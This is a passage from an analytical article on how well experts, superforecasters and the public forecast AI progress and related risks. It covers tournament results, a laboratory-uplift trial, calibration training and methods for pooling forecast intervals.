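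4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to change its own.

Participants explained their reasoning at each stage, writing more than five million words in total. They all forecast the risk of global catastrophe and human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, and some chose to answer all 45. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting each other's forecasts.

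The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion didn't materially change either group's forecasts. The format may have made persuasion harder. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, remembers a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then the participant had forgotten the details of the question.

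Some forecasts did move, though, such as those for the cost of the most expensive AI training run. A commenter on the Planned Obsolescence post, quoting the tournament's report, says that the experts started much higher than the superforecasters and came down after discussion, while the superforecasters went up a little. Both groups ended at only $100 million to $180 million for 2030. Planned Obsolescence considered this far too low and expected the cost to pass $1 billion by 2025. If that was right, the discussion made the experts less accurate. Expert forecasts from the end of the tournament may also partly reflect what the superforecasters thought, so the first-stage answers would give a cleaner comparison.

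### Ahead on AI, level overall

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which presumably counts each deadline as a separate question. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the outcomes of four AI questions. Three were about the benchmarks MATH, MMLU, and QuALITY, the last of which tests reading comprehension on long passages. The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

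| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four but still underestimated progress. If the benchmark figures are the probabilities of a score at least as high as the actual one, the MATH result was at about the experts' 79th percentile and the superforecasters' 91st. An outcome at the 79th percentile is unremarkable by itself, which may be why Steinhardt, according to Planned Obsolescence, thought machine-learning researchers had forecast MATH and MMLU reasonably well, even though the institute concluded that both groups underestimated AI.

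The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, but there it made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million.

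Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, about the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and wasn't statistically significant. A clear advantage on the four AI questions can easily disappear in this average. If the experts were better by 0.85 standard deviations on each of those four, and the superforecasters by 0.1 on each of the other 34, the two groups would tie.

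Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Participants had months to think and teammates to argue with, so effort may explain some of this gap.

### Forecasters against two simple rules

The Forecasting Research Institute also tested two formulas on the resolved questions, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either formula. The group's median did better, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula and no evidence that it beat the trend formula.

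The institute's explanation is that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule is hard to beat on unlikely events. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 30 independent events a 3% chance of happening. There's a 40% chance that none of them happens, in which case a rule that always assigns 0% gets a perfect Brier score and beats the forecaster on every question.

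The best score on a benchmark can only rise, and on the hard benchmarks in this field it has usually risen a lot, so the tournament result isn't a reason to forecast that AI benchmark scores will stay the same. Hypermind's forecasts for MATH and MMLU were much too low, but they were closer to the outcome than the starting scores were. AI Digest's median forecasts were also closer than the starting scores on all five of its benchmarks. Both sets of forecasts are group medians, which are usually more accurate than individual forecasts, so they don't contradict the finding about individual participants.

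The trend rule is a stronger alternative. It outperformed individual forecasters in the tournament without using any subject knowledge, and neither enthusiasm nor timidity can affect its forecasts. But its tournament result was again an average over all 38 questions, most of which had nothing to do with AI, and new benchmarks often have too few past scores to define a trend.

### Forecasting a laboratory trial

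In the other study, forecasters expected too much of AI. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, ran a randomised trial to see whether language models help novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants had eight weeks to try several of the tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, with all the materials but minimal instructions. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use several language models from summer 2025, some without their usual biosecurity safeguards. The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus.

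In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results before they were known.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and language models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
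| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The actual percentages correspond to about five successes in the first group and four in the second, so the trial couldn't detect a small effect of the language models in either direction. But the forecasts were too high for luck in the trial to explain. With four successes among 77 people, the true success rate is probably between 2% and 13%, and even the superforecasters' 16% is above that range.

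The virologists' biggest mistake was overestimating how many novices would succeed without language models. They predicted 30%, more than four times the actual share, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is for a beginner. The superforecasters did better mostly because they estimated this baseline more accurately. The virologists expected a slightly larger gain from the models in percentage points, but a smaller one in proportion, since their forecasts rose by a third while the superforecasters' doubled. These gains are differences between group medians, so individual forecasters may have expected something else.

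The comparison is also noisy because there were so few forecasters. None of the differences between groups that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant at the 5% level. The closest was the gap between the virologists and everyone else on the language-model group (40% against 20%, p = 0.065). When they repeatedly resampled their forecasters, the superforecasters came out lowest and the virologists highest in more than 75% of the samples.

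Epoch AI mentions another study in which superforecasters and biology experts greatly underestimated, rather than overestimated, how much AI could help in biology. An AI system might answer written questions well without making a beginner any better at handling cells, so forecasts of test scores and forecasts of what people achieve with AI can be wrong in opposite directions.

### Comparisons within AI forecasting

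The AI Digest survey didn't compare experts with superforecasters, but Epoch AI did split its respondents by when they expected human-level AI. Those who expected it by 2030 scored slightly worse on the five benchmarks than those who expected it later (median scores of 0.023 and 0.088). The average scores differed by 0.07 (p = 0.39), which implies a margin of error of about 0.17 either way, so a small advantage for either group is possible. That margin only accounts for which people happened to answer, and a year of faster progress could also have reversed the order.

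In this survey, people who expected human-level AI later tended to forecast lower benchmark scores, but the two views don't have to go together. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who expected human-level AI in the early 2030s, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. An important part of their disagreement is how much benchmark scores show about progress towards human-level AI. Two people with views like these could give the same forecast for Cybench and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive.

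Two respondents with strong credentials finished in the top 4%. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting professionally, came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks near the top of forecasting contests, came 14th. Their rankings don't show that experience helped, because Epoch AI picked them out after seeing the results and may not have mentioned equally experienced people who did badly.

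Skilled forecasters sometimes predict AI benchmarks better than AI researchers do. In 2021, the skilled forecasters Steinhardt had paid at Hypermind came closer on MATH than he did. The order reversed the next time. In *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt compared several sets of forecasts for MATH and MMLU, and ranked his own near the top and Hypermind's last.

On LEAP, the differences between groups depend on the question. Experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same median forecast for METR's time horizon at the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected an 8-hour horizon sooner than experts did. But superforecasters' forecast for self-driving cars' share of ride-hailing trips in 2030 was less than half the experts'. Superforecasters may therefore be more cautious about how fast people adopt a technology than about a measurement with a well-known upward trend.

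### Why the groups differ

One possible explanation is that superforecasters rely more on *base rates*, or how often similar things have happened in the past. Big changes are rare in most fields, so people who start from base rates usually expect less change than specialists do. This fits the published comparisons well, except the one on METR's time horizon. Superforecasters expected less progress than the experts on the four AI outcomes and both climate technologies, and less success from novices in both arms of the laboratory trial. They were less accurate than the experts on AI benchmarks and more accurate on the rest.

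A forecaster who leans against change will usually score slightly better than one who doesn't, and occasionally much worse. On one tournament question, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while experts gave 9%. Under a logarithmic score, the superforecasters will score 0.08 higher than the experts if he doesn't and 2.2 lower if he does. Their forecast has the better expected score if the true chance is below about 3.7%. We can't determine which group had the better judgement from the outcome of this one question.

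Nobody seems to have measured how much the experts or superforecasters used base rates, and past experience can also support different forecasts. The tournament's teams argued both that advanced AI would take longer, because earlier forecasts of it had a poor record, and that it would come sooner, because recent progress had been faster than predicted. Superforecasters may also have influenced each other. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar note that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting what superforecasters would say, but no better at predicting what experts would say.

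Inside knowledge of AI methods could explain why the experts gave higher probabilities on the benchmarks. Someone who knows why a model fails at algebra may also know that a fix is close. But this advantage isn't reliable. Steinhardt had that kind of knowledge in 2021 and still forecast too little progress, and the virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, made the least accurate predictions about it. Alternatively, the AI experts in the tournament may have been more up to date. The best MATH score had jumped to 50% by the month the tournament began, and people working in AI had probably noticed.

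A more sceptical explanation is that the tournament's experts were enthusiasts, drawn to the subject because they already believed AI would change everything. The sample gives some reason to suspect this. Readers quoting the report under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement say that 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, and that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suggests that experts willing to spend months on such an unusual project are more open than most to unorthodox ideas.

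However, Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near term. If enthusiasm had inflated the benchmark forecasts, it should have shown in the near-term answers. The AI experts' benchmark forecasts were also too low, so any enthusiasm they had didn't raise them enough. The same pattern appeared in climate technology, where excitement about AI can't explain it, though people in any field may overestimate how soon its problems will be solved. Enthusiasm explains the gap on extinction risk better than the gap on MATH.

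Short-term accuracy doesn't show which group to trust on those longer-term risks either, although the tournament's organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero.

Luck could also explain part of the difference. If a group is calibrated, the actual score on a benchmark is equally likely to land at any percentile of its forecast. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the experts gave a 30% chance to a score at least as high as the actual one, and the superforecasters gave 12%. How surprising these averages are depends on how closely the benchmarks move together.

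| Chance of an average this low for a calibrated group | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent benchmarks | 12% | 1% |
| Three benchmarks that move exactly together | 30% | 12% |

The truth is somewhere between the two rows, so bad luck is a reasonable explanation for the experts' errors but a less convincing one for the superforecasters'. The odds are probably a little better for both groups, because the institute highlighted these benchmarks as surprises.

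Parry and colleagues ranked forecasters of the laboratory trial on 12 questions with known answers. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. If the groups had been equally good, the chance that all 17 virologists would miss the top 15 would have been about 1.5%. The virologists did think differently from the others, but all 12 questions were closely tied to a single study, so luck in that study's result could affect the whole ranking. If novices had turned out to be good at laboratory work, the virologists would have been at the top.

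### Centre, width and skew

Nearly all of these comparisons, including the laboratory medians, the climate medians and LEAP's time horizons, show where each group thought the outcome would fall, but not how sure its members were.

The tournament's probabilities for AI outcomes depend on both the centre and the width of the forecasts. Superforecasters gave the actual MATH score or better a 9.3% chance, and experts gave it 21.4%. Suppose the superforecasters' forecasts followed a bell curve with a median 20 points below the actual score, which would imply a standard deviation of 15 points. The experts' figure could then come from equally wide forecasts with a median only 12 points too low, or from the same median with a standard deviation of 25 points. The first would mean that the experts knew more about where AI was heading, while the second would mean only that they were less certain. The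 ranking of laboratory forecasters has the same limitation, because its score rewards both accurate centres and suitably narrow ranges.

On LEAP's question about self-driving trips, the experts' range between the 25th and 75th percentiles is 27 percentage points wide, compared with 16 for superforecasters and 15 for the public. In log-odds, the experts' and superforecasters' ranges are nearly equal, at 1.82 and 1.79, and the public's is narrower, at 1.56. By this measure, the superforecasters were about as uncertain as the experts on this question but forecast lower values. We can't tell whether any of these ranges was wide enough until the 2030 figure comes out.

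Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the actual result, would be the natural test of interval width. But Epoch AI reports it only for all AI Digest respondents together, not separately for experienced AI researchers and newcomers, or for people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and the rest. An analyst with the individual answers could calculate these figures quickly, although a difference in coverage could again come from the groups' medians rather than their interval widths. Comparing widths directly among people with similar medians would avoid this problem.

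Even less is known about skew. The superforecasters' range for self-driving trips was skewed upwards much more than the experts' range. Leaving extra room above a cautious best guess would be a sensible way to use base rates in a fast-moving field, but this is a single forecasting question that has not yet resolved, and the figures are group medians. No published study of AI benchmarks appears to have compared the skew of experts' and superforecasters' intervals and checked it against the outcomes.

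## What training, feedback and pooling change

An organiser can try to improve the answers of any group of forecasters by giving them a short course beforehand, having them study how their earlier forecasts turned out, or combining their answers into one. The evidence on training and feedback comes almost entirely from subjects other than AI, but LEAP provides real examples of pooled AI forecasts.

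### An hour of training

The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, ran large randomised experiments on training. Over four seasons between 2011 and 2015, volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe the tournament's first two seasons. In the first season, they randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to no training or to one of two online modules, each about 45 minutes long. Volunteers in the scenario module learned to imagine more possible futures, draw decision trees and avoid predicting too much change. Those in the probability module learned to start from how often similar events had happened, to average estimates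 from models, polls and expert panels, and to extend past trends when forecasting a continuous quantity. They were also warned about overconfidence.

The team later merged the modules and added advice on politics, such as finding out what the most powerful people want. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared trained and untrained forecasters in all four seasons.

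| Season and training | Untrained people | Trained people | Untrained Brier score | Trained Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability | 152 | 119 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1, scenario | 152 | 113 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | 194 | 205 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 116 | 97 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 | 102 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These Brier scores add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so they run from 0 to 2, twice the range used for the AI Digest questions. If every question had two possible outcomes, the first season's gain would mean the typical gap between forecast and result fell from about 46 percentage points to 44. That gain is small, but it took each person less than an hour.

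Chang and colleagues counted only people who answered more than 30 questions in a season. This could have distorted the comparison, because trained people answered fewer questions in the first season. But Mellers and colleagues found a benefit from training in the first two seasons without that cut-off.

Trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of each eight-to-ten-month season. They could reopen the module at any time, so this doesn't show that a single session keeps working for years.

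The training made forecasters less overconfident and better at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't. For a benchmark forecast, the first improvement would roughly correspond to a better interval width and the second to a better central estimate. This is only an analogy, because nobody in these experiments gave a range for a quantity like a benchmark score.

Some of the benefit of training may also have come from extra work. In the third season, trained people made an average of 4.3 forecasts per question, compared with 1.9 for untrained people. After allowing for such differences, Mellers and colleagues found that training still helped in the first two seasons. Someone who answers an AI survey only once would miss any benefit from updating.

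It's unclear which lessons mattered most. In the fourth season, trained forecasters ticked boxes for the principles they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes, meaning groups of similar past events, had a better average score (0.17) than those with no box ticked (0.37). But forecasters chose which principles to use, and a comparison class is probably easiest to find when the question is easy.

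Some of the lessons could make AI forecasts worse. For example, advice against predicting too much change is sensible in politics, where most possible upheavals don't happen, but forecasters have more often predicted too little change on new AI benchmarks.

Mellers and colleagues give an example of base rates failing in politics. Forecasters were asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of 2011. Such clashes happened in about 20% of comparable periods, and the best forecasters started near that figure and lowered their forecasts as time passed. Then a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Steady forecasts of about 15% and 19% would have earned those scores.

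A single surprise doesn't count against the training, since anyone who gives 15% to many events should expect some of them to happen. But the choice of comparison class matters. For a new benchmark, a useful class would be the yearly gains on earlier benchmarks that also started with low scores. A forecaster who applies the same lesson by asking how often technology changes dramatically in a year will make a forecast that is too low.

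### Learning from past errors

Feedback made ranges less overconfident in quiz experiments by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, but they remained too narrow. Students saw how poorly their first ranges had done, then answered new questions. The share of true values outside their 98% ranges fell by nearly half, to roughly a fifth, which was still about ten times the intended 2%. The share inside their 50% ranges rose from about a third to a little over two-fifths.

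If errors follow a bell curve, the 50% ranges had widened to about 85% of the width they needed, and the 98% ranges to just over half. The students mostly learned to give wider ranges. Their central estimates probably didn't improve much, because learning the true figure for egg production is little help in estimating other quantities.

Such a gain may not carry over to new topics. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1980) gave people detailed feedback after each session of 200 probability judgments. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

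Studies of feedback seem to conflict partly because they test different kinds. *Outcome feedback* means telling people the right answer after each question. *Summary feedback* covers many answers, for example by showing someone that only 60% of the events they called 80% likely happened. Chang and colleagues cite several studies in which feedback improved calibration. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) cites others, including one by Martin and Mandel (2025), as evidence that outcome feedback doesn't improve it.

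The difference makes sense, because a single outcome can't show that someone was overconfident.

Results from the Good Judgment Project's returning volunteers also suggest that seeing scores isn't enough to improve forecasts. In the second season, untrained veterans who had already received a season of scores and rankings averaged 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third season, the veterans did worse than the newcomers (0.36 against 0.33). Volunteers chose whether to return, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

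Most earlier calibration training, including work by Stone and colleagues (2023), combined expert instruction with personal feedback. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* tested a simpler method on 300 novices, who judged how likely white blood cells in images were to be cancerous. They first made 100 judgments and saw the right answer after each one. For the next 100, they saw the prediction of an AI system that was right 94% of the time. In the final phase, they had no help.

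One group saw the AI system's original probabilities, which were less confident than its accuracy justified. A second group saw corrected, more confident probabilities, and a third saw only "cancerous" or "not cancerous". Only the first group became better calibrated. At the start, about two-thirds of the cells they called 90% likely to be cancerous were cancerous, according to a curve fitted to their answers. By the end, just over three-quarters were.

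This group's ability to tell the two kinds of cell apart improved no more than the other groups' did. They had become more cautious in general, without learning which cells deserved the most caution. Similarly, a forecaster in interval training might learn to widen every range by half without learning which quantities are hardest to predict. The experiment tested people on one task in one session, so it can't show whether the gain lasts or carries over to other tasks.

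AI forecasters also have few outcomes to check their forecasts against. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* notes that measuring one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more judgments. At the AI Digest survey's rate of five benchmarks a year, collecting 100 would take twenty years, even if every outcome were independent. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that forecasts of human-level AI have produced few results anyone could learn from.

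Forecasters can practise on questions with known answers instead. Open Philanthropy's *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes an automated calibration game that the grant-maker commissioned for its staff and released to the public. A player can get through a hundred questions quickly. The experiments suggest that this practice would help forecasters who give ranges that are too narrow, but it couldn't teach them how fast AI benchmark scores rise.

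### Three remedies for anchoring

None of this training specifically targeted anchoring. People who want to resist an anchor can consider reasons they might be wrong in the opposite direction, write down an extrapolation before looking at the latest score, or work from several baselines. Experiments have directly tested only the first of these methods.

Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues published the best-known test in 2000. They asked car experts to estimate the value of a used car after hearing either a high or a low price. Some experts first had to say why that price might be wrong, and their estimates depended less on it. General warnings seem to help less. Chang and colleagues conclude from earlier research that telling people about a bias is the cheapest approach but also the least effective.

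A Cybench forecaster could use this remedy by listing reasons why the best score might end the year far above the current 35%, such as new models due for release, recent jumps on similar tests, or unpublished results that are already higher. Asking only "why might I be wrong?" could instead produce reasons for expecting even less progress, which would strengthen the anchor.

No published experiment appears to have tested the second remedy, writing down the extrapolation first, on its own. The Good Judgment Project included trend extension in its probability module along with several other lessons, but measured only their combined effect. There is still a practical case for the remedy, because individual forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. Forecasters who write down that formula's answer first have to justify departing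 from it.

An extrapolation can also become an anchor, which is one argument for pooling. For example, three published doubling times for METR's 80% time horizon imply a horizon of between 3.4 and 5.8 hours at the end of 2026. A forecaster who writes down all three results starts with a range instead of a single number. The geometric average of the three, which suits a quantity that grows by doubling, is about 4.4 hours.

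However, these three baselines all start from the same latest result, so all three became too low when METR published a much higher one during LEAP's survey. To get baselines with different weaknesses, a forecaster should vary the starting value or the method as well as the growth rate. The probability module included averaging several estimates, but again only in combination with the other lessons.

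### Two ways to combine intervals

Organisers usually report one forecast for a whole group. Suppose two people forecast a benchmark score, one with a mean of 40 and the other with a mean of 70. Both describe their uncertainty with a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, so their 80% intervals run from 33.6 to 46.4 and from 63.6 to 76.4.

The organiser can average the *quantiles*. Averaging the two 10th percentiles and the two 90th percentiles gives a combined 80% interval from 48.6 to 61.4, which is the same width as each person's own interval.

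Or the organiser can average the *probabilities* that the two people give to an outcome below each possible score. The first person gives a 20% chance to an outcome below 35.8 and the second gives practically none, so the average is 10% and 35.8 is the combined 10th percentile. By symmetry, the 90th percentile is 74.2. The combined 80% interval therefore runs from 35.8 to 74.2 and is three times as wide.

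Averaging quantiles gives a combined 80% interval of 48.6 to 61.4, even though each forecaster thinks there is only about a 4% chance that the outcome will fall in that range. The interval would be the same if the two means were 50 and 60, because its width doesn't depend on how much the forecasters disagree. With those means, averaging probabilities would give a much narrower interval than before, from about 46 to 64.

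The better method depends on the outcome, as the interval scores show (lower is better).

| Outcome | Quantiles averaged | Probabilities averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 13 | 38 |
| 64 | 39 | 38 |
| 70 | 99 | 38 |
| 80 | 199 | 96 |

The narrow interval does better if the truth lies between the two forecasts, which is likely if their errors are random and in opposite directions, while the wide one does better if one of the forecasters is right. Suppose the first forecaster expects the leading company to keep its results secret and the second expects it to publish them. The company will do one or the other, so a score near 55 is unlikely.

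If both people had judged their uncertainty correctly and made independent errors, their means would differ by 30 points or more in fewer than 1 in 40,000 cases. So at least one of them is almost certainly overconfident, and averaging their quantiles keeps that overconfidence in the combined forecast.

### How LEAP pools its experts

Murphy and colleagues create LEAP's pooled distributions by averaging probabilities. They first fit a curve to each panelist's answers, using a beta distribution for percentages, which have a lower and an upper limit, and a gamma distribution for quantities with only one limit, such as investment. They then mix the curves, using the same weights they use to make the panel resemble the people they invited.

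The variance of the mixture splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each person's distribution + variance of people's means

In the two-person example, the experts' own uncertainty contributes 25 to the variance and their disagreement contributes 225, or 90% of the total. Across LEAP's questions, Murphy and colleagues found an almost even split between the two, so a typical expert's range leaves out about half of the variance. The pooled distribution's standard deviation is therefore about 1.4 times what an expert's own uncertainty would give.

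The split between the experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement with each other varies with the question and the date. For the share of US working hours assisted by generative AI, the pooled standard deviation grows from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 for 2030, while the share of the variance due to the experts' own uncertainty falls from 65% to 53%. Measured as standard deviations, disagreement grows by a factor of about 4.5 and the experts' own uncertainty by about 3.5. For the revenue share of AI-discovered drugs, the experts' own uncertainty rises from 41% of the variance for 2030 to 48% for 2040.

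Murphy and colleagues warn that their pooling method isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts. They cite a result by Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting that averaging the probabilities of well-calibrated people produces a forecast that is no longer calibrated. The combined forecast is too wide because disagreement between forecasters adds width, even though the group's average is usually closer to the truth than the individual forecasts are.

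The table illustrates this for a large group whose members' central estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each member's error is partly their own and partly shared by the whole group. The last two columns show how often, in the long run, the group's combined 80% interval contains the true value.

| Share of error variance common to everyone | Members' own intervals | Coverage, quantiles averaged | Coverage, probabilities averaged |
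|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Correct width | 93% | 97% |
| Half | Half the correct width | 64% | 88% |
| Four-fifths | Correct width | 85% | 88% |
| Four-fifths | Half the correct width | 53% | 66% |

If people judge their own uncertainty well, averaging quantiles comes closer to 80%. If they are overprecise, averaging probabilities is safer, because their disagreement restores some of the missing width. In the last row, neither method makes the interval wide enough, because the members are all wrong in much the same way and disagree too little to reflect how uncertain they should be.

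Pooled yes-or-no forecasts can need the opposite correction. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the Good Judgment Project beat the simple average of the crowd by combining training, teamwork, elite teams and better algorithms. Its best algorithm gave some forecasters more weight, favoured recent forecasts, and pushed the combined probability further from 50%.

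Making a combined forecast more confident than the average can help when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose three people begin at 50% and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their forecast to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with all three pieces should be at about 93%. If all three had read the same article, 70% would be right. AI forecasters mostly look at the same published scores, so an organiser who made their combined forecast much more confident would often be counting the same evidence several times.

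### Errors that don't cancel

Pooling works best on errors that differ from person to person. Suppose every member of a group is 10 points too low because of a shared anchor, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average of 100 forecasts will be about 10 points too low, give or take 1.5. Increasing the number of forecasts to 10,000 narrows that margin to 0.15 points but doesn't reduce the 10-point error from the anchor.

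The AI Digest survey included an outdated Cybench score that was 10 points too low, which may have lowered the median forecast. If respondents simply added their own expected gain to that score, their overestimates and underestimates of the gain would have partly cancelled, but the 10-point error would have remained in the median however many people answered.

Letting forecasters see each other's answers doesn't remove such an error either, although it can make them look more accurate. Mellers and colleagues found that people who saw the crowd's forecasts scored better than those who didn't, and that people in teams scored better still. These scores measured individuals' accuracy, not that of the combined forecast.

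In the example above, the members' average squared error is 100 from the shared anchor plus 225 from their own errors, or 325 in total. If everyone moves halfway towards the group's average, the total drops to about 156, but the group's average stays 10 points too low. Teams can do more than this when their members exchange information. In the tournament, people who wrote more comments to their teammates tended to be more accurate.

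In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. The difference in accuracy between experts and superforecasters was much smaller.

Both groups thought AI was very unlikely to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Any weighted average of their probabilities would fall between the two, so averaging could not have corrected an error that both had made in the same direction. Their similar forecasts don't prove that the groups shared an anchor, since they could have been too cautious for different reasons.

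An organiser can better deal with a shared anchor before anyone answers. If half the respondents had seen OpenAI's figure for o3 on FrontierMath and half had seen Epoch AI's lower one, any pull towards the number they saw would have differed between the halves, and pooling the forecasts would have averaged the two effects. That wouldn't have helped if both figures had been too low.
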